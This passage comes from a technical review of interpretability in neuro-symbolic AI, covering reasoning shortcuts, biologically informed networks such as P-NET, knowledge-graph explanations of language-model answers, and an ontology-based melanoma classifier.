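The most direct remedy is to label the concepts, but neural-logical models were supposed to avoid that work. In the worst case, people would have to label every combination of concepts, because a flexible network could learn the labeled combinations correctly and get the rest wrong. In the test with even and odd digits, concept labels alone barely helped DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks, which also needed spreading. Labels raised the concept score of a third kind of model, which uses the rules only as a penalty during training, but only from 0.2 to 21.5.

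A version that requires less labelling is to label a few typical examples of each concept, called prototypes, and train the network to recognise new cases by their similarity to them. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) reports that this method learns much better concepts, both on artificial tasks and on BDD-OIA. It works best if examples of the same concept form a distinct cluster inside the network, which is more plausible for handwritten digits than for "the road is clear". *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) adds that earlier versions of the method need a new hand-written training objective for every task.

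Another approach is to train the network on several tasks that share concepts. On a small set of digit pairs, Marconato and colleagues found that DeepProbLog's concept score was 0.0 when it learned only sums and 37.6 when it learned only products, but 99.8 when it learned both. However, the extra tasks need their own labels, and it can be hard to tell whether they rule out every shortcut. The overview's example has two training pairs, 4 and 5, and 3 and 2. A network could read 4 as 5 and 5 as 4, and likewise swap 3 and 2, and still get the correct sum and product for both pairs, because the order of the digits affects neither result. Marconato and colleagues write, incorrectly, that only the intended reading does this. A third task, deciding whether the first digit is larger, would rule out the swapped reading.

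Reconstruction requires no extra labels. A second network must redraw the input from the concepts and some unnamed values for style, such as handwriting. If the first network labels both 2s and 5s as "4", the second lacks the information to draw the right digit. But if only 5s are labelled "4", the second can learn to draw a 5 for every "4", so reconstruction prevents merged concepts but not swapped ones. In the test with even and odd digits, it left DeepProbLog's concept score at 0.1 and lowered its answer score from 85.1 to 79.8. Street scenes are also much harder to redraw than digits.

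An ontology can help by adding facts about how the concepts relate. Song and Hoehndorf (October 2026), in *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, reduce the weight of any combination of concepts that breaks an axiom. They multiply the combination's weight by e^(−βλ), where λ is the weight of the axiom and β sets the strength of the whole ontology. If λ and β are both 1, the combination keeps 37% of its weight.

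Suppose the ontology states that red and green lights exclude each other. When a pedestrian crosses in front of a car that has a green light, the swapped model reports both a red and a green light, so its reading loses weight and the correct one does not. Banning this combination outright would be risky, because a photograph can show a red light for one lane and a green light for another. Song and Hoehndorf prove that a single wrong axiom can make training break down if the axioms are absolute, while errors in soft axioms have a limited effect.

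They also find that an ontology helps only if it resolves an ambiguity that the answers leave open. If two readings break the axioms equally often, the ontology doesn't change their relative weight. As with "Spot" and "X7" in the bird ontology, axioms can rule out meanings that don't fit the pattern of relations, but they can't identify which of the remaining meanings is right.

### Showing which concepts are in doubt

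If no practical remedy removes the shortcuts, a model can still indicate which of its concepts are unreliable. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) trains several recognisers to solve the same task with concepts that differ as much as possible, then averages their outputs. One recogniser may treat pedestrians as red lights and another may treat red lights as pedestrians, so the average is uncertain for both concepts. If all the recognisers agree on green lights, confidence in that concept stays high.

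This requires training five to ten recognisers, and the shortcuts remain. But it shows users which parts of an explanation to distrust, and it can reduce the labeling needed, because annotators can begin with the most uncertain concepts.

A single ordinary recogniser can't usually express this kind of doubt, because it predicts each concept independently. For example, a model may be shown an image of a 1 and a 0 and asked whether the two bits differ. Two readings fit the answer "different": 1 and 0, or 0 and 1. A model that accounts for the shortcut should give each reading a probability of 50%. But if it predicts the bits independently, with 50% for each value, it gives 25% to each of the four combinations, including "0 and 0" and "1 and 1", so it puts the chance of "different" at only 50%.

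van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models*, solve this with one model that fills in the concepts over several steps, so that later concepts can depend on earlier ones. According to the 2025 overview, its estimates of its own uncertainty are at least as good as those from BEARS.

The overview also lists results for ten types of remedy. Researchers had tested only four of them on BDD-OIA, including concept labels and prototypes, and none removed every shortcut.

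### Do foundation models solve the problem?

Foundation models are large models trained on broad data, such as captioned images from the web. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) advocates starting with one as the recogniser, since it already connects the word "pedestrian" with pictures of pedestrians. Marconato and colleagues expect this to help, because learning from captions resembles learning from concept labels and from many tasks at once. Such a model seems unlikely to swap pedestrians and red lights completely.

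Smaller errors are still possible. The overview cites studies from 2025 in which models that handle images and text failed to recognise some basic visual concepts, as a language model did with the robots' knees in the previous section. Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes. But if a developer trains a foundation model further on "stop" and "go" labels alone, shortcuts become possible again, because nothing in that training penalises a change in what "pedestrian" means.

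Some systems also let a language model choose the symbols and write the rules. *Concept-RuleNet* (Sinha, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) criticises earlier systems for deriving symbols only from class names, so that the symbols may have little to do with the images. Its system first collects visual concepts from a sample of the training images, and a separate model then checks how clearly each symbol appears in a new image. The overview describes a related failure, "symbol hallucination", in which a language model makes up poorly grounded symbols and a program that uses them, yet reaches high accuracy.

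When a model learns its rules as well as its concepts, both can be wrong in ways that cancel out. Suppose a car's model sets "pedestrian" to true only when there is no pedestrian, and learns to stop when "pedestrian" is false. The car will still stop for every pedestrian. Concept labels would correct the symbol, but the overview warns that even accurate concepts do not guarantee correct rules.

In specialised fields, a small number of labels may help more than a larger pretrained model. *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning* (2026) trained a recogniser with labels for only 1% of the concepts. In a medical case study where the test images differed from the training images, the recogniser did significantly better than DINOv2, a general image model from 2023. This comparison doesn't show how the strongest models of 2026 would do. Developers can check any of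 these models, like a recogniser trained from scratch, by having people label the concepts in a sample of images and comparing these labels with the model's symbols.

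## What does a network wired to follow an ontology reveal?

Biologists who want a network with named units rarely have concept labels to train it on. People can't read the activity of a cell's "DNA repair" from a list of its mutations the way they can label pedestrians in a photograph. Since about 2018, biologists have instead used large ontologies of the processes in a cell as wiring diagrams. Each hidden unit, or group of units, stands for one term in the ontology, and two units are connected only if the ontology relates their terms. Biologists call these models "visible" or "biologically informed" neural networks.

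### DCell, a network in the shape of a yeast cell

*Using deep learning to model the hierarchical structure and function of a cell* (Ma et al., 2018) presents DCell, a network that predicts how well yeast grows after some of its genes are deleted. The network's structure comes from the Gene Ontology, which arranges the parts and processes of a cell from specific to general. Each term has a group of 20 to 1,075 units, because a single number may not be enough to describe a process with several functions. Each group takes input from the groups for the terms directly below it and sends output to the groups for the terms directly above it. One unit at the top gives the predicted growth.

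The Ideker Lab at the University of California San Diego developed DCell and trained it on about 12 million measurements, mostly of yeast with two genes deleted. DCell predicted growth more accurately than earlier methods. *Incorporating biological structure into machine learning models in biomedicine* (Crawford and Greene, 2020) reports that it did about as well as a neural network without DCell's restrictions on its connections.

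To explain a prediction, a researcher enters the deleted genes and looks for groups with high outputs. If the group for DNA repair has a high output, the researcher infers that the deletions affect growth by disturbing DNA repair. Ma and colleagues found that 484 groups, or 21% of the total, accounted for 80% of the importance for predicting growth.

### One tumour's path through P-NET

In *Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery*, Elmarakeby, Hwang and colleagues (2021) applied the same idea to patients. Their network, P-NET, distinguishes primary prostate tumours from metastatic ones that resist hormone treatment. They had data on 1,013 tumours, 680 primary and 333 resistant.

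P-NET receives three numbers for each gene, which record whether the tumour has a mutation in it, extra copies of it or missing copies. These feed a unit for that gene. Above the genes are five layers of increasingly general pathways, which are sets of molecular reactions that carry out a task together. The pathways and their relations come from a database called Reactome. Each layer computes

y = tanh[(M ∗ W)ᵀx + b]

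where x is the layer's input, W its weights and b a list of constants. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. M is a mask of ones and zeros that multiplies the weights one by one, so a zero removes a connection that Reactome does not contain.

Suppose a tumour's only change is extra copies of MDM4, a gene whose protein can block the tumour suppressor TP53. If the weight for extra copies is 0.9 (the weights here are invented) and the constants are 0, the MDM4 unit outputs tanh(0.9), or 0.72. MDM4 belongs to a pathway that regulates TP53. If the connection from the MDM4 unit to that pathway's unit has a weight of 0.8, the pathway's unit outputs tanh(0.8 × 0.72), or 0.52. This output feeds into the units for more general pathways, and a final function turns the result into a probability that the cancer is metastatic.

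The mask leaves about 71,000 weights, compared with more than 270 million if each layer were fully connected to the next. P-NET classified 83% of the test tumours correctly. Its AUC, the chance that a random resistant tumour scores higher than a random primary one, was 0.93. An ordinary network with the same number of weights did worse, but the difference was statistically significant only with 500 or fewer training tumours. In two other groups of patients, P-NET correctly classified 73% of primary tumours and 80% of metastatic ones.

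P-NET, however, makes a separate prediction from each hidden layer and averages them. One of these predictions comes straight from the genes, so MDM4 can affect the answer without passing through any pathway. Pedersen, Tesileanu and colleagues (2023), in *Reusability report*, found that P-NET performed about as well with two hidden layers as with six, so its accuracy does not depend on most of the named levels.

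### From an importance score to the laboratory

Elmarakeby and colleagues ranked the units with a method called DeepLIFT. It compares the network's output for a tumour with its output for a reference input, then divides the difference among the units of a layer. They scored each unit by adding up its shares over the test tumours and ignoring the sign of the total.

Among the top genes were AR, PTEN, RB1 and TP53, all known to drive prostate cancer. The scores for AR came mainly from extra copies, those for TP53 from mutations and those for PTEN from missing copies. MDM4 also ranked highly, which was less expected, and the team investigated it further:

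- In an earlier experiment that raised the activity of 17,255 genes or gene variants in prostate cancer cells, high MDM4 activity was associated with resistance to the hormone drug enzalutamide.
- When the team disabled MDM4 with the gene-editing tool CRISPR in four types of prostate cancer cell, the number of living cells fell by about 50–80% within 12 days.
- A drug that blocks MDM4 and its relative MDM2 worked better on cells with a normal TP53 gene than on cells with a mutated one, as expected if MDM4 acts by blocking TP53.

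This is good evidence that MDM4 matters in prostate cancer and that P-NET can suggest useful experiments. But the experiments tested a gene, whose identity is known from the input data. They did not test whether any pathway unit's value matches that pathway's activity in a tumour. A much simpler method might also have found MDM4, since extra copies of the gene were far more common in resistant tumours than in primary ones (p < 0.00001).

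### The right wiring with the wrong meaning

The wiring determines which genes can influence a pathway's unit, but not what the unit computes from them. P-NET is trained only to predict whether each cancer is primary or resistant, so its training doesn't require the TP53 unit to measure TP53's activity. DCell's larger groups of units can carry even more information unrelated to their names, as leaky concepts do.

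In the MDM4 example, the TP53 pathway's unit had a value of 0.52. If we reverse the sign of every weight into and out of this unit, its value becomes −0.52 but P-NET's answer stays the same, because the two reversals cancel. Both versions fit the data equally well, so a researcher could read the same pathway as switched on in one trained network and switched off in another. DeepLIFT's scores would be the same for both versions, but they can differ between networks when a gene belongs to two pathways, because one network may rely mainly on the first pathway and another on the second, with almost the same predictions.

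A 2026 preprint, *The illusion of interpretability in biologically informed neural networks*, tested this problem under ideal conditions. A "teacher" network with known weights generated noise-free data, and a "student" network with identical wiring was trained on those data. The student could reproduce the teacher's outputs perfectly and still have the wrong gene-to-pathway weights and pathway activations. This happened in classification, regression and survival tasks, and with different biological structures and network depths. Real data are noisier and real databases contain errors, so there is little reason to expect better from a network trained on patient data.

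The preprint concludes that such networks need additional constraints. Some designers already allow only positive weights, so that signs can't flip, but that would be a poor fit for a gene such as MDM4, which inhibits TP53. A more direct option is to measure the activity of some pathways in the same samples and train their units to match, as in a concept bottleneck model. Selby, Jakhmola and colleagues (2025), in *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration*, reviewed 86 papers and found no conclusive demonstration that the units' activations reflect both the data and the biological wiring.

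### Training the same network again

A network begins training with random weights, so two runs on the same data can produce different networks. Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023), in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, trained P-NET 50 more times from different starting weights. All the networks predicted about equally well, and many units had similar importance scores in every run, but the scores of other units varied between runs. In each of the two layers nearest the output, the most important unit in the published network ranked second in the new ones.

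DTox, a network that predicts whether chemicals are toxic, was much less stable. The correlation between the importance scores of any two runs ranged from 0.98 to −0.98. At the lower extreme, the units that scored highest in one run scored lowest in the other. Esser-Skala and Fortelny recommend averaging the scores over many runs, but among the 25 models of this kind they reviewed, they found only one that its designers had trained repeatedly.

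### Important, or just well connected?

Averaging over runs doesn't remove a bias that every run shares. A few genes and pathways in a biological database have very many connections, partly because biologists have studied them more. More information passes through their units, which can make them look important whatever the disease.

Elmarakeby and colleagues anticipated this and divided a unit's score by its number of connections if that number was more than five standard deviations above the average. This correction affects only extreme cases, and it starts abruptly. If the limit were 50 connections, a unit with 50 connections and a score of 10 would keep that score, while a unit with 51 connections would drop from 10 to about 0.2.

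Esser-Skala and Fortelny tested whether any bias remained after this correction. They first created artificial data in which every gene was altered in every metastatic tumour and normal in every primary one. All genes were then equally informative, so any difference in importance had to come from the wiring. Some units still scored consistently much higher than others across repeated runs.

In a second test, they kept the real tumours but assigned the labels "primary" and "metastatic" at random. P-NET then predicted no better than chance on new tumours, yet its importance scores correlated at 0.48 with those from the real labels. A unit's importance was also closely related to how many other units could reach it through any number of steps, which a count of its direct connections does not capture.

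They therefore proposed subtracting the scores obtained with random labels from those obtained with the real labels. After this correction, AR and MDM4 still stood out, but TP53 had a negative score. Other research has established that TP53 plays a part in metastatic prostate cancer. The negative score means only that TP53's position in the network could explain its high ranking, so the ranking is not further evidence of that role.

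The correction also made explanations more specific to each disease. When Esser-Skala and Fortelny trained P-NET separately on lung, breast, colorectal and prostate cancer, the original importance scores for different cancers had correlations of 0.55 to 0.83. After the correction, the correlations fell to between −0.02 and 0.47, which suggests that much of what the original scores showed reflected Reactome rather than the particular cancer.

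### Shuffling the connections

If the biology in the wiring matters, a network with rearranged connections should perform worse. According to *How a yeast cell helps crack open the 'black box'* (2018), a press release about DCell, the virtual cell "knows" that a rearranged version is not biologically possible. Later studies of other networks have had mixed results on whether rearranging the connections worsens performance.

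Pedersen and colleagues shuffled P-NET's connections while keeping their total number the same. They trained 30 networks with the real wiring and 30 with shuffled wiring, and the shuffled ones performed significantly worse. They concluded that the biological information is important to P-NET's accuracy.

Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity is All You Need*, ran a similar test on 15 networks, including P-NET, with 20 runs for each version. The real wiring was not significantly better in any case, and the shuffled wiring was significantly better in three. The table gives some of the averages. All are AUCs except for drug response, which is measured by R², the share of variation that the network explains.

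| Network | Task | Real wiring | Shuffled wiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-NET | Primary or metastatic prostate cancer | 0.899 | 0.887 to 0.896 |
| PINNet | Alzheimer's disease | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| PathCNN | Long or short survival | 0.745 | 0.746 |
| DeepKEGG | Return of cancer | 0.892 | 0.897 |
| PathDNN | Drug response | 0.801 | 0.806 |

P-NET has a range because Caranzano and colleagues shuffled the links from genes to pathways, the links between pathways, or both.

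The two studies of P-NET may conflict because their methods differed. Pedersen and colleagues used the same 102 test tumours every time, which makes small differences easier to detect, but their result could reflect something peculiar to those patients. Caranzano and colleagues drew new training and test sets for each run. Their P-NET results varied by about 0.02 from run to run, enough to hide a real difference of 0.01. They also kept each unit's number of connections the same, whereas Pedersen and colleagues report preserving only the total. Part of the loss Pedersen and colleagues measured may therefore come from breaking up the highly connected units. Either way, any benefit of the real wiring for P-NET's accuracy seems small.

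Shuffled networks also found known disease genes about as well as the real ones. With the real wiring, 21 of DeepKEGG's 100 most important features were already linked to tumours, compared with 20 when the wiring was shuffled. Because the genes themselves carry the signal, a network with meaningless pathways can still rediscover known genes, a result that designers often present as a sign that their network has learned real biology.

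Caranzano and colleagues suggest that biological wiring helps because it has few connections, which is useful when there are many genes and few patients. Another explanation is that the databases are incomplete. In *Large sample size and nonlinear sparse models outline epistatic effects in inflammatory bowel disease* (2023), wiring from the pathway database KEGG did no better than random wiring, and only a third of the genes in the data could be linked to a KEGG pathway. The other genes can't contribute to any named pathway, and the network has no node for a process that nobody has catalogued, although models trained on proteins contain features that no database names.

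Two studies from 2026 are more favourable to biological wiring. In *HINN prioritizes multi-omics biomarkers associated with cognitive decline*, shuffling the connections of a network that predicts cognitive test scores increased the squared error for most tests. On some tests, however, networks with altered connections had a slightly lower absolute error, a measure that gives less weight to large errors. The real wiring may therefore mainly prevent a few large errors.

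Nordenstorm, Baghdassarian and colleagues (2026), in *Biologically informed neural network models are robust to spurious interactions via self-pruning*, added random false connections to a network that models signals inside cells. On three datasets, training weakened the false connections more than the ones from the database, as long as the penalty on large weights was strong enough. The data therefore helped separate real connections from false ones, which would be hard to explain if the wiring were irrelevant. But errors in a database are unlikely to be random, and weakening false connections can't restore missing ones.

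Even a clear advantage for the real wiring would show only that it groups genes usefully, not that the pathway units have the right values. The claim that such wiring makes a network interpretable is still common. *Biologically Informed Deep Neural Networks for Multi-Omic Integration* (2026), for example, introduces these models as "enhancing interpretability" by embedding known structures in the network.

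## Can a knowledge graph explain a language model's answer?

P-NET takes its pathways from a curated database, but training determines what each pathway's unit computes. Such a database can also be kept outside the network. A program looks up facts in a knowledge graph, adds them to a language model's input as text and shows them to the user as the reason for the answer. Training cannot change what these facts mean, but the model's answer may not depend on them.

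### From a question to a path of facts

Luo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning on Graphs*, built an early system of this kind, RoG, that later work often uses for comparison. It draws on Freebase, a graph of about 126 million facts. One of their examples asks what type of government the country with the "Northern District" has. RoG handles it in five steps:

1. **Identify the entities.** Someone or some program matches "Northern District" with an entry in Freebase. Luo and colleagues took these matches as given.
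2. **Plan.** A language model writes a sequence of relations that should lead to the answer: "first-level division of", then "form of government".
3. **Retrieve.** A search program follows these relations and finds the path Northern District → Israel → parliamentary system.
4. **Answer.** The language model reads the question and the retrieved paths, and answers "parliamentary system".
5. **Explain.** The model writes out the path as its reason.

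The plan names relations but no facts, so if Israel changed its form of government, someone could update one link in the graph without retraining the model. RoG writes three plans per question and gives the model every path that fits any of them. In theory, the probability of an answer is therefore a sum over plans:

P(answer | question, graph) = Σ P(plan | question) × P(answer | question, plan, graph)

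On WebQSP, a standard set of questions about Freebase, RoG's top answer was correct 85.7% of the time, compared with 64.4% for the same language model, LLaMA 2, without the graph or RoG's training. On CWQ, where questions need more steps, the figures were 62.6% and 34.6%.

In another published example, the question is which stadium was home to the team that won the 1946 World Series. RoG retrieved two paths. Both run from the 1946 World Series to the St. Louis Cardinals and then, by the same relation, to a stadium, which is Busch Stadium in one path and Roger Dean Stadium in the other. RoG answered "Busch Stadium" and cited the first path. Because the relations in both paths are identical, the cited path cannot explain why RoG chose that stadium. The choice probably came from what the model had learned in training about where the Cardinals play. The path also doesn't show when the team played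 at Busch Stadium. Luo and colleagues present ChatGPT's answer, "Sportsman's Park", as a hallucination, although the team did play there in 1946.

### Newer systems and the facts they miss

Many later systems explore the graph in several rounds instead of committing to a plan. In *GraphWalker* (2026), the language model has two tools, one that lists all of an entity's relations and another that returns the facts for the relations the model selects. *Teaching LLMs to See Graphs* (2026) names GraphWalker and a similar system, TRACE, as the state of the art on WebQSP and CWQ.

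Systems that generate whole paths have improved too. GCR, a 2025 successor to RoG, restricts the language model to writing paths that exist in the graph. *Reward on Path* (2026) compares GCR with a newer method on questions whose answers are in the graph. The newer method found a correct answer to 92.4% of WebQSP questions and 80.3% of CWQ questions, compared with 89.6% and 71.1% for GCR.

Accuracy does not show where an answer came from, however. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Clearing the FoG*, therefore also measured whether a graph search ever returned the correct answer, and what share of the supporting facts the system retrieved. They trained their system, FoG, on questions built backwards from known facts. For example, "What is the capital of Chile?" could become "What is the capital of the country where Pablo Neruda was born?", which takes one more fact to answer. FoG receives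 a reward the first time it retrieves each supporting fact, but no reward for facts it only remembers.

The table compares FoG with RoG, GCR and three other systems that explore a graph. Think-on-Graph and Plan-on-Graph prompt an existing language model to explore the graph, while KG-R1, like FoG, trains a model with rewards. WikiWebQuestions and GTSQA are sets of questions about Wikidata. All figures are percentages.

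| System | Language model | WikiWebQuestions: correct | GTSQA: correct | GTSQA: graph returned the answer | GTSQA: supporting facts retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No graph | GPT-4o-mini | 68.1 | 16.5 | – | – |
| RoG | Qwen2.5-7B | 68.7 | 42.5 | – | – |
| GCR | GPT-4o-mini | 71.3 | 37.5 | – | – |
| Plan-on-Graph | GPT-4o-mini | 71.9 | 39.3 | 35.7 | 25.4 |
| Think-on-Graph | GPT-4o-mini | 72.8 | 42.4 | 51.0 | 37.3 |
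| KG-R1 | Qwen3-4B | 73.0 | 47.7 | 61.4 | 54.1 |
| FoG | Qwen3-4B | 76.9 | 50.5 | 65.3 | 58.6 |

GPT-4o-mini did almost as well on WikiWebQuestions without a graph as when it explored one with Think-on-Graph, so most of Think-on-Graph's correct answers there could have come from the model's memory. The graph made a much larger difference on GTSQA.

Plan-on-Graph answered 39.3% of the GTSQA questions correctly, but its searches returned the correct answer for only 35.7%, so at least 9% of its correct answers never appeared in anything it retrieved. Think-on-Graph may also fall back on the model's own knowledge when it reaches its search limit, according to *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026). FoG retrieved the most evidence but still missed about 41% of the supporting facts.

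### True facts, good support and real causes

When a system presents a path through the knowledge graph as its reason, a user may assume that the facts in the path are true, that they support the answer, and that they caused the model to give it. Any one of these assumptions can be false even if the others are true. The accuracy of the facts depends on whoever built the graph.

A fact in the graph can be true without supporting the model's answer. Suppose the question is "Where was Marie Curie's husband born?" and the graph correctly states that Marie Curie worked in Paris. Pierre Curie was born in Paris, but where his wife worked is not evidence of that. RoG's training could encourage this mistake, because Luo and colleagues taught it to plan from the shortest paths between the entity in a question and the correct answer. The path through "worked in" has one step, while the proper path through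 "husband" and "born in" has two.

*RANGER* (2026) makes the same objection to rewarding a system for any path that reaches the answer. *Explore-on-Graph* (2026) calls such paths "spurious" and uses a second language model to remove them from the training data.

Even a knowledge-graph path that supports an answer well may not have caused the model to give it. *GRACE* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the currency of the country whose capital is Paris. The path Paris → France → euro is true and fully supports the answer "euro", but almost any language model would give that answer without the path.

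In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, Canedo (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 125 questions with facts from Wikidata, and let them use their own knowledge as well. With the right facts, the answers had an average F1 score of 0.627 out of 1. When he replaced all the facts with those for an unrelated question, the score fell to 0.231. With these irrelevant facts, the models still scored 0.551 on questions they could already answer without a graph, but only 0.006 on the rest.

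So the models usually did not need the facts for questions they could already answer. A system that displayed the correct path for such a question would show true and relevant facts that made little or no difference to the answer.

But the model may still use a fact from the graph that it doesn't need. If its memory and the graph both lead to "euro", deleting the fact from the graph won't change the answer, whichever source the model relied on. Replacing "euro" with "French franc" in the graph is a better test. The model is following the graph if it then answers "French franc", and its memory if it still answers "euro".

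### Deleting and replacing facts

Pham and colleagues built such tests for 4,028 questions. Each question comes with five versions of the graph: intact, with a necessary link removed, with plausible alternatives added, with well-connected but irrelevant entities added, and with the answer replaced by a false one. The model picks from four options, including that the information is insufficient.

When a necessary link was missing from the graph, a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 recognised this 55% of the time. The other 45% of its responses included wrong guesses as well as remembered answers, so that figure does not measure how often the model relied on memory. Marking the most relevant facts helped when the graph supported an answer, but made the model worse at noticing a missing link. A separate check on whether the facts were sufficient raised the recognition rate from 55% to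 68%, but also made the model refuse some questions it could have answered.

Other evidence suggests that systems follow altered facts quite often. Canedo cites an attack by Zhao and colleagues in which false facts added to a graph reduced RoG's F1 score from 70% to 38%. This is a security weakness, but it also shows that many of RoG's answers depend on what it retrieves. *MissDiag* (2026) tested a range of systems on incomplete graphs and found that removing facts next to the answer did the most consistent harm, while removing facts around the starting entity could make no difference or even help.

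Instructions also affect the results. When Canedo told the models to use only the facts provided, the F1 score fell from 0.579 with the right facts to 0.005 with irrelevant ones. The models scored close to zero because they declined to answer, even when they could have answered from memory, so the drop doesn't show that their other answers were faithful to the graph. A path from Paris to the euro might lead a model to treat answering as allowed, while the answer itself could still come from memory.

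The same instruction required the models to quote the facts they had used. On average, 85% of the quoted facts matched one in the input. A match shows that the fact was in the input, but not that the model used it.

Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz (2026), in *Why Neighborhoods Matter*, tested citations more directly. An agent based on the language model Mistral Small 4 explored a graph and cited entities to support its answer. The team then altered the graph and ran the agent again, using 25 questions that the model could not answer from memory. They also tested two stricter agents, one that had to submit its evidence before its answer and one that could cite only entities it had visited.

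| Change to the graph | Unrestricted agent | Evidence before answer | Only visited entities cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 80% | 72% |
| Cited entities removed | 36% | 32% | 40% |
| As many uncited items removed at random | 84% | 76% | 80% |
| Everything except cited entities removed | 68% | 28% | 24% |
| Visited but uncited entities removed | 68% | 68% | 60% |

Removing the cited entities roughly halved accuracy, while removing random others had little effect, so the citations identified evidence that mattered. But they were incomplete. The agent that had to submit its evidence first was correct on 80% of questions with the whole graph and 28% with the cited entities alone. The agents typically visited ten to twelve entities and cited about two, and the uncited ones may have helped them navigate the graph.

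Each question is worth 4 percentage points, so the smaller differences mean little. Between 31% and 36% of the agents' answers changed even when the removals were random, perhaps partly because answers vary between runs.

These results favour showing users the outcome of a deletion test instead of the retrieved path. *KGRAG-Ex* (2025) removes entities, links and whole sections of a path and reports which removals change the answer, much as OCCAM removes concepts from photographs. The method requires many extra runs, and it can miss a fact the model used if the model also learned that fact in training, because removing it from the path may not change the answer.

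### Letting the ontology choose the content

In the systems described so far, the language model determines the answer and the graph supplies evidence. Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026), in *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, instead use an ontology and rules to determine what an explanation contains, and use a language model only to reword it.

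A robot and a person inspected a tray of 12 metal cases together in 18 recorded runs. Each run was measured by its duration, the number of inspections and a "cost", which was the number of times the robot's judgement was uncertain. A value counts as typical if it falls within the shortest range that contains at least 68% of the runs (13 of the 18). A rule in the knowledge base classifies a run as typical only if all three of its values are typical.

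To compare two runs, a program selects the relevant facts and joins them into stiff but correct sentences. A language model, gpt-oss-20b, then has to shorten and simplify the text without changing its meaning. In the published example, the final text describes Plan X as "cheaper, faster, shorter, and better" than Plan Y, calls X typical and Y not, and gives the numbers for each.

The team did this for all 153 pairs of runs at three levels of detail. Readability is the Flesch score, which is higher when words and sentences are shorter. Similarity runs from 0 to 1.

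| Level of detail | Words before | Words after | Readability before | Readability after | Similarity of the two texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 28 | 19 | 87.0 | 86.3 | 0.71 |
| Medium | 742 | 105 | 67.6 | 80.7 | 0.87 |
| High | 1,789 | 132 | 48.2 | 84.6 | 0.79 |

When a simulated user asked for a shorter version, the model cut the most detailed explanations from 121 words to 61, and similarity fell from 0.79 to 0.71.

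These explanations are faithful to the comparison, since the rules produced the label "atypical". They do not explain why the robot was uncertain about a particular case, which depends on its image-recognition model.

Rewording can also introduce errors that the team's measurements would not detect. The similarity score only compares how often each word occurs in the two texts. "Plan X is cheaper than Plan Y" and "Plan Y is cheaper than Plan X" contain the same words, so they would get a perfect score even though they contradict each other. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues looked through the explanations for unexpected content but did not count factual errors.

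The clearest failure was in style. For one pair, the model cut 4,876 words to 941 but listed almost every difference one by one, and the readability score fell from −18 to −147. The published example has smaller flaws. The model wrote "28.20 time units" although its input gave no unit, and it kept "costs 0", which most readers would think refers to money rather than the robot's doubts.

Other work suggests that factual errors in such rewording are common enough to matter. In *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026), several language models summarised each of 90 graph queries in one sentence. Only o1-preview, o3-mini and a DeepSeek reasoning model gave correct and complete summaries more than 70% of the time. Reversing the direction of a relation was one of two changes that occasionally caused complete failures. Newer models probably do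 better. A developer could also use a program to turn the reworded text back into facts and compare them with the originals.

### Graphs and ontologies that language models write

People wrote the robot's ontology, and RoG used an existing graph. Many organisations have neither, so they use language models to extract entities and relations from their documents, or to draft the ontology itself.

Zhang, Meroño-Peñuela and Simperl reviewed the literature on automated knowledge graph building and interviewed 13 specialists for *Towards Explainable Automated Knowledge Engineering with Human-in-the-loop*. They found that extracting facts and building taxonomies are often automated but still need human oversight, and that checking the results relies heavily on human effort. Many specialists were concerned about how opaque the models are. They wanted plain-language explanations that indicate how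 confident the model is, and found existing ones too complex and not informative enough.

The interviews describe how specialists work, not how often they reject what a language model writes. Sun and colleagues studied a narrower task, in which a language model judged whether a path of facts supports the answer to a question. It agreed with human annotators on 93% of 200 paths. The annotators were graduate students judging facts from Wikidata, so the result may not carry over to specialised fields.

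We can also learn little from it about ontologies, where a single mistake can spread much further. If a language model wrote "is the same as" instead of "is a kind of" in the bird ontology's line on flickers, every spotted woodpecker would count as a flicker. A reasoner would find no contradiction unless another axiom ruled this out, so someone who knows birds would have to notice the error.

Explanations built on a knowledge graph are also weaker when a language model wrote the graph. If the model adds a fact from memory and later retrieves it to support an answer, the path through the graph only repeats the model's own earlier claim. Storing the source passage with every extracted fact would let users check the fact against text the model did not write.

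## How far do experts agree on the categories an ontology gives them?

Birdwatchers agree on which birds are flickers, so someone who knows birds can correct a faulty axiom about them. Medical specialists often agree much less, and two of them may choose different terms from the same list for the same picture. An explanation in experts' terms may therefore match one specialist's judgment but not another's.

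### Eighteen features of moles and melanomas

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built a system that distinguishes melanoma, the cause of most skin cancer deaths, from nevi (moles) in magnified photographs of the skin. They first compiled an ontology of 18 features. Ten, such as "grey patterns", count towards melanoma, and eight, such as "only one pattern and only one colour", count towards nevus. This ontology is more like a checklist than the bird ontology is, because almost the only relation in it is that the nevus features, with one exception, imply the absence of melanoma features.

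Fourteen dermatologists used this list to annotate 3,611 images. They knew each diagnosis from a biopsy and had to justify it by choosing features and outlining them on the image. One dermatologist annotated every image and the other 13 annotated 200 to 300 lesions each, so every lesion had at least two annotators. When the annotators chose different features, the team kept them all.

The system works like a concept bottleneck model with a hand-written task predictor. A network predicts the features, and the system classifies the image as melanoma if the network finds at least two melanoma features. An extra penalty during training pushes the network to focus on the regions the dermatologists outlined. The system's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on melanomas and on nevi, was 81%, compared with 80% for an ordinary network.

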